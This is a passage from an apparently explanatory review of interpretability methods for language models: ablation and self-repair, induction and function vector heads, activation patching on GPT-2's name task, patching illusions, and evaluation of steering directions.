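Suppose two heads compute the same thing, and the model's output is the larger of their values, max(a, b). Normally a = b = 1.

| Head a | Head b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Present (1) | Present (1) | 1 |
| Removed (0) | Present (1) | 1 |
| Present (1) | Removed (0) | 1 |
| Removed (0) | Removed (0) | 0 |

If a model needs at least one of two attention heads to produce a behavior, removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behavior. A researcher who only removes one head at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Adding up the effects of single removals is therefore a poor way to estimate what a group of components does.

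GPT-2 small contains a similar case. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of the right name normally exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the name movers together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

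Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 experiments, and larger groups would take many more. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads S first, then measure how much the effect of removing each other head u has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

In the two-head example, head b scores 1 − 0 = 1, while a head with no role scores 0. On GPT-2 small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. Ranking the heads by ordinary single ablation gave 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

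Gong and colleagues also needed a baseline, because any damage might make other heads more important. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and damage caused. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups (40%), so the backups matter specifically when the name movers are missing. The method's main limit is that someone must already know which heads to remove first.

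### Self-repair

When a component is removed from a language model, other components commonly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, they compare the component's direct effect on the logit of the correct token with how far that logit falls when the component is removed. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but the logit falls by only 0.2 without the head, self-repair is 0.3.

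In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, resampling from 15 alternative prompts for each. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer also did so less when the removed layer no longer promoted it. These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. An earlier theory had attributed backups to dropout.

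Rushing and Nanda then tested several families of models on ordinary text, removing one head at a time. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. The rescaling step alone made up for very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

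The name "self-repair" fits this last case poorly, since no component does anything to replace the missing head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single explanation could cover self-repair as a whole, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of standing opposition does. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to different points between "true" and "false" and measured what 81 later components contributed. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in a straight line with the signal; 52 of these components opposed it and 16 passed it on. The contribution of a backup that switches on in an emergency would instead stay flat until the signal was weak enough, and then rise.

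The straight line is weaker evidence than it may seem. Ahmad and colleagues checked it at settings between those they had used to fit it, so other smooth curves might have passed as well. They also chose the components for their links to words like "true" and "false". But work on undamaged models also points to standing opposition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it has written. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion.

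This layer-by-layer pattern cannot fully explain backup heads, because it is absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found them. Ahmad and colleagues' account does fit seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test, but *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, the heads that suppress repeated tokens did so less and less, until almost no suppression was left, while backup heads responded more strongly.

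Whichever explanation is right, an ablation measures the effect of removing a component after the rest of the model has adjusted. That is what a developer who plans to delete the component needs to know, but it can greatly understate how much the component contributes to the intact model's answer. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter much more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides the most important ones. Components of borderline importance are easier to misclassify because of repair.

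### Induction heads and learning from examples

The longest-running use of ablation to test a structural explanation concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to do better on later parts. For example, a user might give ten English words with their French translations, then an eleventh English word, and the model translates it with no change to its weights.

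Olsson and colleagues proposed that most in-context learning comes from *induction heads*. They define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- *Prefix matching:* the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying:* the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Induction heads complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, for example, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs". In the simplest version, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head then attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token. This takes two layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer has no induction heads. In larger models, some induction heads also match similar items instead of identical ones, including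 one that attended to the right words in a translation of the same sentence.

Much of the evidence in the original paper was correlational. Olsson and colleagues followed dozens of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose sharply early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same short window. (A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.) One-layer models showed neither the sharp rise nor induction heads. Olsson and colleagues noted that the two changes could have a common cause, because models may learn to combine layers at this point, which could produce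 induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning at the same time.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports two interventions. The first changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough to form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. The second removed heads from trained models with one to six layers. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For small models that also had MLPs, the paper describes the ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads produced most of the in-context learning. It has no ablations for its full-scale models, so its claim about large models rests on correlation and on analogy with small ones.

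Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix matching, replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their means, and compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers. They measured accuracy on tasks that the model could learn only from the prompt. In one, the label was "Foo" for letter sequences like X H X H and "Bar" for random ones. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt; guessing would score about 50%.

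| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. Removing them lowered accuracy on the letter task by 32 percentage points, compared with 5 for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, which is their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy on the letter task fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as without the heads. This links the drop to the induction pattern more directly than removing whole heads can.

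Results on ordinary language tasks were more mixed. For each task, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. On hate speech detection, removing induction heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random heads did.

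Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, suspected that a second kind of head caused much of this. A function vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find such heads, they average a head's output over normal prompts for a task, substitute that average for the head's output on a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both this score and the induction score, but function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function vector mechanism.

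They tested 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. Like Crosbie and Shutova, they first found that removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the gap between the effects of the two ablations grew with model size.

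Self-repair could hide the importance of induction heads here if the spared heads take over. Rushing and Nanda saw no sign that models repair the loss of induction heads, though they call this observation anecdotal. The comparison also favors function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on tasks of this type (using separate tasks for selection and testing), but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Sparing the mixed heads also leaves open which of their two functions matters. These objections weaken the claim that function vectors are the main mechanism more than they weaken the finding that heads specialized in induction contribute little.

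Yin and Steinhardt traced part of the disagreement to the choice of measure. When they used the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, the order reversed, and induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Copying names and phrases makes later text easier to predict, but does little to help a model work out that a task calls for opposites.

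The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. In small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all of the improvement in prediction over the course of a text, and they contribute to it in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova's results also support the idea that induction heads help models learn arbitrary patterns from a prompt, though nobody has repeated those tasks while leaving function vector heads intact. The claim that induction heads are the main reason large models learn tasks from examples has not held up in the models tested, but even the largest of these are small by current standards.

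Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on the example-based tasks also began to rise. Function vector heads emerged around step 16,000, and many of them had started out as induction heads. Induction heads might be a stage that models must pass through, but testing this requires strengthening or suppressing them during training rather than removing heads from a finished model.

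## Copying activations between runs: activation patching

Activation patching replaces the information in a component, whereas an ablation removes it. A researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one layer's activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark or its location, and later layers can use it.

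Activation patching uses the same operation as resample ablation, but the researcher chooses the second prompt so that there is a definite answer to look for.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Patching takes three runs:

1. *Clean run:* the model gets a prompt on which it shows the behavior, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. *Corrupted run:* the model gets a similar prompt with a different right answer.
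3. *Patched run:* the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored clean value and lets all later layers recompute.

The GPT-2 name task from the previous section is a convenient example. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps the names: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The score in all three runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

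$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the score is 3.7 in the clean run, −3.7 in the corrupted run and 1.1 in the patched run, recovery is (1.1 + 3.7)/(3.7 + 3.7) = 4.8/7.4, or about 0.65. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "Mary". Values outside this range occur because some components lower the score. A patch can have a large effect without changing the model's choice. A recovery of 0.4, for instance, would give a score of about −0.7, so the model would still prefer "John".

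The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find, because patching changes only the activations that differ between the two runs. Both prompts above call for a person's name, so patching between them can't reveal how the model works out that a name comes next. In both, the right answer is the first name mentioned. A head that encodes only "the answer is the first name" has the same output in both runs, so its recovery is 0 even if the model depends on it.

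### Restoring and inserting

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to recover the answer when everything else is corrupted. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean value is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model answers correctly when their combined value is 1.

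| How the model combines the heads | Restore one clean value | Insert one corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough: max(a, b) | 0 becomes 1: the answer returns | Stays at 1: no change |
| Both heads must agree: min(a, b) | Stays at 0: no change | 1 becomes 0: the answer is lost |

Restoring finds interchangeable parts but misses parts that work only together, while inserting does the opposite. A researcher testing whether a structure produces a behavior therefore has reason to do both. A structure that is "sufficient" in these experiments is sufficient only with the rest of the model running, which supplies everything the two prompts have in common.

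Researchers apply the same tests to a *circuit*, a set of components and connections thought to carry out a behavior. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four versions of these tests.

| Prompt | What the researcher changes | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupts the circuit | Performance collapses |
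| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | Performance returns |
| Clean | Corrupts everything outside the circuit | Performance holds up |
| Corrupted | Restores everything outside the circuit | Performance stays poor |

### How GPT-2 chooses the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small handles sentences like the one about Mary and John. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. The right name is the model's top prediction less often, because a third word can outscore both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that this stricter measure of accuracy is about 80%.

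Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with a variant called path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head. Path patching changes the head's activation only along chosen routes, for example its direct route to the output, so it separates the head's own effect from effects that pass through other heads. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, and its main part works in three steps:

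1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before, and where.
2. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more heads lower the logit of the correct name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Eight others are the backups that take over when the name movers are missing.

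Separate checks supported some of these roles. When Wang and colleagues computed what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away, the model scored the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not raise the error rate (0.4%). This is good evidence because it uses new inputs and leaves the activations alone, although, as Wang and colleagues concede, someone could have found such sentences without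 knowing the circuit.

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. However, the test left all the MLPs intact, and the circuit's 26 heads are not sufficient without them, since removing all the MLPs after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task.

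A circuit could also pass this test while missing half of the mechanism. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one, either will reproduce the model's performance. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results, which should match if the circuit is complete. The results matched when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for mismatches found sets where the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so part of the model's mechanism for this task must lie outside the circuit.

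The 87% figure is a poor measure of whether a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, even though removing heads at random readily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

### One head and fifteen features

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) repeated the patching on a small scale and then asked whether features that look important have much effect. Across 30 prompt pairs, the three heads with the highest recovery were the name movers Wang and colleagues had identified. Their recovery scores were 1.02 (head 9 in layer 9), 0.32 and 0.11, while one of the opposing heads scored −0.54.

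If 1.02 is a share of the gap, one head by itself restores slightly more than the whole preference. That would be surprising when several heads contribute, so the figure may instead be in logits, or about 14% of a gap of 7.4. The ranking of the heads is the same either way.

Munigety also trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9. Each of the study's 16 names had at least one feature whose mean activation was 30 or more when the name was the right answer and 7 or less when it was the repeated name. Such a feature could be labeled "Mary is the answer", but these activations alone don't show that the model uses it to choose "Mary".

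Ablation gave partial support. Removing one of these features lowered the score by an average of 0.67 on sentences where its name was the answer, and barely affected other sentences. Removing the 15 most selective features together lowered the average score only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 98% of sentences. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant routes to the answer. But the ten most selective features respond to ten different names, so removing all 15 may disable only one relevant feature for any given sentence. Removing every feature that responds to the same name would test redundancy better.

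Across ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56). Munigety measured selectivity by dividing a feature's mean activation when its name was the answer by its mean activation when that name was the repeated one. The "Sid" feature had a ratio of 322, and removing it lowered the score by 0.34. The "Jane" feature had a ratio of only 19, but removing it lowered the score by 1.16.

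With ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. It also depends heavily on "Sid" and "Eve", the two most selective features, and shrinks to about −0.24 without them. This evidence is too weak to show that selective features are generally *less* influential, but it does show that ranking features by selectivity would have been a bad way to find the influential ones in this model.

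Rewording the prompts as "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to" barely changed the head's recovery (0.96) or how strongly the features were active, but it reduced the average effect of removing a feature from 0.89 to 0.42. So a feature can remain a reliable sign of an answer while contributing less to it. It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere, because the study used one small model, one task and a small SAE.

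### A patch can switch on an unused pathway

So far the patches have replaced whole components. If a model stores a property along a direction, though, a researcher may want to copy only that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

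Here, a patch copies activations from the "source" run into the "base" run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output even when the patched component plays no part in the behavior.

Suppose, for example, that a two-number activation is (−1, 0) for the base prompt and (1, 0) for the source prompt, and that the output equals the second number. The first number differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction *causally disconnected*. They call the second direction *dormant* because the second number could change the output but is 0 for both prompts.

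Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's position on this line is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Multiplying the difference by v gives (1, 1), so

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output changes from 0 to 1. The diagonal picks up the difference between the prompts from the first number and writes part of it into the second, producing an activation that neither prompt ever produces. Other patches have no effect:

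| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the model stores the property there and uses it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Part of the signal that steers the name movers encodes whether to avoid the first or the second name. To locate this part, they patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names at the start. A successful patch misdirects the name movers, so the model prefers the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched. They applied it to an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and separately to the residual stream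 after the same layer.

An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one computes 3,072 numbers internally but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation cannot affect anything later. In the middle column of the following table, 100% means that the patch eliminated the preference for the correct name, and higher values mean that it reversed the preference.

| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
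|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, keeping only what the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and copying the entire MLP activation did not help at all. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights in the same position, and patching it had an even stronger effect. The result therefore reflects the MLP's position, between heads that send the signal and heads that read it, more than anything the MLP has learned. They expect most MLPs in such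 positions to contain such a misleading direction.

They advise patching in the residual stream where possible, since all information at a token has to pass through it. They also advise looking for evidence beyond the change in output, such as which heads write to the direction and which read from it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

The two-number example has another interpretation. On each prompt, the activation has equal values along the two diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the output is proportional to the difference between them. One could say that the model carries the property along both diagonals, but their effects cancel out. On this reading, the patch reveals an existing signal by changing one value without the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this is mathematically possible, but find it unlikely in GPT-2 because the same thing happens with random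 weights and because exact cancellation in one MLP after another would be a strange coincidence.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". Some of them had developed distributed alignment search. They think these directions reflect how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions also rules out directions that everybody accepts.

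Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second plus the third, which gives x. The third value carries the signal, so patching it is legitimate. Patching along the sum of the first two directions has the same effect on the output but is supposedly illusory. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third direction that doesn't affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 raised the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so the legitimate direction failed this test.

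The 20% comes from using a vector shorter than 1 in a formula that assumes a length of 1. With a vector of length 1, the patch gives the full 5. The wider criticism still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too. This network has only one output, so every direction that can affect it has the same readable part, and removing the disconnected part cannot separate good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, the evidence for an illusion also includes the failure of the whole-MLP patch, which does not depend on this test.

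Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction switched at most 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Removing half of a preference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several heads share this signal, so a single component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. A different objection to a related experiment, on facts about landmarks, is that the direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may simply have learned to produce one answer.

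Both groups nevertheless locate the signal in the same place. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching a direction in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP switched about 4%. The groups disagree mainly about what an explanation should cover. A dormant pathway may be useful to someone who wants to control a model, but a patch that works only by creating activations no prompt produces is weak evidence about why the model normally behaves as it does.

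### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found many that did so without error. Each of these circuits had several consistent accounts of what its neurons compute. They then started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that match its intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms have different intermediate values. When both inputs are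 1, "at least one input" is true and "not both" is false, while both steps of the second algorithm are false.

Researchers score how well an algorithm matches a network by patching the neurons that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the same network, and both scored perfectly. Each also matched several different sets of neurons.

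Larger networks and richer tasks might rule out more candidate explanations, but nobody can check every candidate in such cases, so finding one that fits is no evidence that it is the only one. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that one could settle for any explanation that predicts the model's behavior or allows someone to change it. A claim that a model is safe *because of* a particular structure needs more, since a rival explanation may point to a different structure, and the two explanations may predict different behavior once a developer changes the model.

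### The score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies that tested parts of a model in this way, and no two used the same method. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they patched components or connections, what replacement values they used, which tokens they changed, whether they started from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether they altered the circuit or everything outside it. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices for published circuits, including the one for names, the scores often changed considerably.

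This is partly because each choice changes what the circuit has to do. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well.

Whether researchers patch components or connections matters for a similar reason. Restoring a head's clean output in a corrupted run sends clean information to every later component, including through connections that are not in the circuit. Patching individual connections can prevent this. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads.

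Results also depend on how performance is measured. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it, and percentages from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Unstated assumptions

Inferring a causal explanation from a patching score requires identification assumptions. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching, and problems with all three have appeared in the name task.

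| Assumption | What happened in the name task |
|---|---|
| The components under test include every causal pathway | A search found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than the model, or the reverse |
| The patch does not activate a dormant pathway | The trained direction in the MLP appears to do so |
| The measure captures the behavior of interest | The model prefers the right name 99% of the time but gives it as its answer less often |

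The coders in the audit described earlier found no section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers, though they read little more than titles and abstracts. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling at random, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

The audit's other counts are less certain. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers appeared to present a score such as faithfulness in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the two coders. The coders' agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.56 on the kind of claim an abstract makes and only 0.26 on whether a paper at least partly discloses its assumptions.

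A paper can also test its assumptions without a section that lists them. Wang and colleagues did not list completeness as an identification assumption, but they defined it, looked for violations and reported the worst ones. This is more informative than a list of untested assumptions, though a reader who sees only the 87% would miss it.

Differences in method can also produce contradictory explanations. Lan et al. describe two peer-reviewed studies, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024), that proposed conflicting mechanisms for the same neural network behavior. A 2025 study concluded that each was partly right and that their experiments had not been comparable. Lan et al. want a public platform where researchers can attach criticism and both successful and failed replications to specific claims, because much of this is now in forum threads and private messages.

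## From finding a feature to controlling a behavior

Activation patching needs a second prompt to copy from, so it suits experiments better than everyday use. A developer who wants a model to refuse more often or invent fewer facts would rather have one fixed change that works on every prompt. One option is to push the model's activations along a direction already found to track a property, such as refusal, but this often fails to change the property.

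### Steering and how to measure it

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The direction can be the difference between the mean activations for texts with and without a concept (the mean difference), a linear probe's coefficients, or the direction of an SAE feature. The model's output weights also contain a direction for each token, and pushing along it raises that token's logit.

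A strong enough push along almost any direction changes what a model writes, so seeing the intended effect is weak evidence by itself. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as a developer asking for JSON (a data format) and a user asking for plain prose. Simple programs checked which instruction each answer followed. At one steering setting, 27.6% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B counted as following the developer, but 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops. Such a loop might well pass a check for plain prose because it isn't JSON.

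Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore counted only genuine text:

$$\text{genuine compliance} = \frac{\text{genuine answers that follow the developer}}{\text{all genuine answers}}$$

This ratio can mislead too, because only about 13 of the 768 answers in the case above were genuine. Readers also need to know how much of the text was intact. With the best direction found, genuine compliance rose from 13.2% to 53.0% at α = 7, but repetition became severe at α = 10.

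Steering can also disturb text that has nothing to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this on neutral sentences from Wikipedia, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities without the push (p₀) and with it (p₁):

$$K = \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) \text{ over the neutral sentences}$$

Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them had the same Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They then compared the directions' effects. Without this adjustment, a direction could look better merely because it disturbs the model more.

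In three models, a push toward "unknown" turned an additional 44, 30 and 18% of uncertain wrong answers into abstentions such as "I don't know". Random directions with the same K, used as a baseline, did this for 7, 9 and 1%.

### Why the best detector may steer badly

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is c + n, where c is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, and n depends on the length of the text and varies much more than c does. The second is n alone. The first number predicts sentiment poorly, but subtracting the second from it gives c exactly, so the best direction for a probe is (1, −1). The mean difference between positive and negative texts is (1, 0) if they are equally long on average.

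A negative text with n = 5 has activation (5, 5). Adding (1, 0) gives (6, 5), the activation of a positive text of the same length. Adding (1, −1) gives (6, 4), which means c = 2 and n = 4, a text twice as positive as any real one and also shorter. The probe subtracts the second number to cancel out length, but making a text more positive doesn't change that number. How much each addition changes the output depends on what later layers compute from the two numbers, and the probe contains no information about that.

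Real activations have thousands of entries, but the same reasoning applies. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance within each class, which describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the best linear detector is Σ⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between this detector and the mean difference:

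$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one corrects more for variation within the classes. The unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension. In the two-number example, as λ shrinks, the direction moves from (1, −1), through (2, −1) at λ = τ, to (1, 0).

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 such directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Detection worked best near λ = τ, where a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best between λ = 10τ and 316τ, where the directions are much closer to the mean difference. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect at the same K. For the last column, they matched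 the texts used for detection to those used for steering.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The 130% figure mainly reflects a weaker effect from steering with the mean difference. On Gemma, that effect fell by two thirds when the steering prompt no longer included an instruction.

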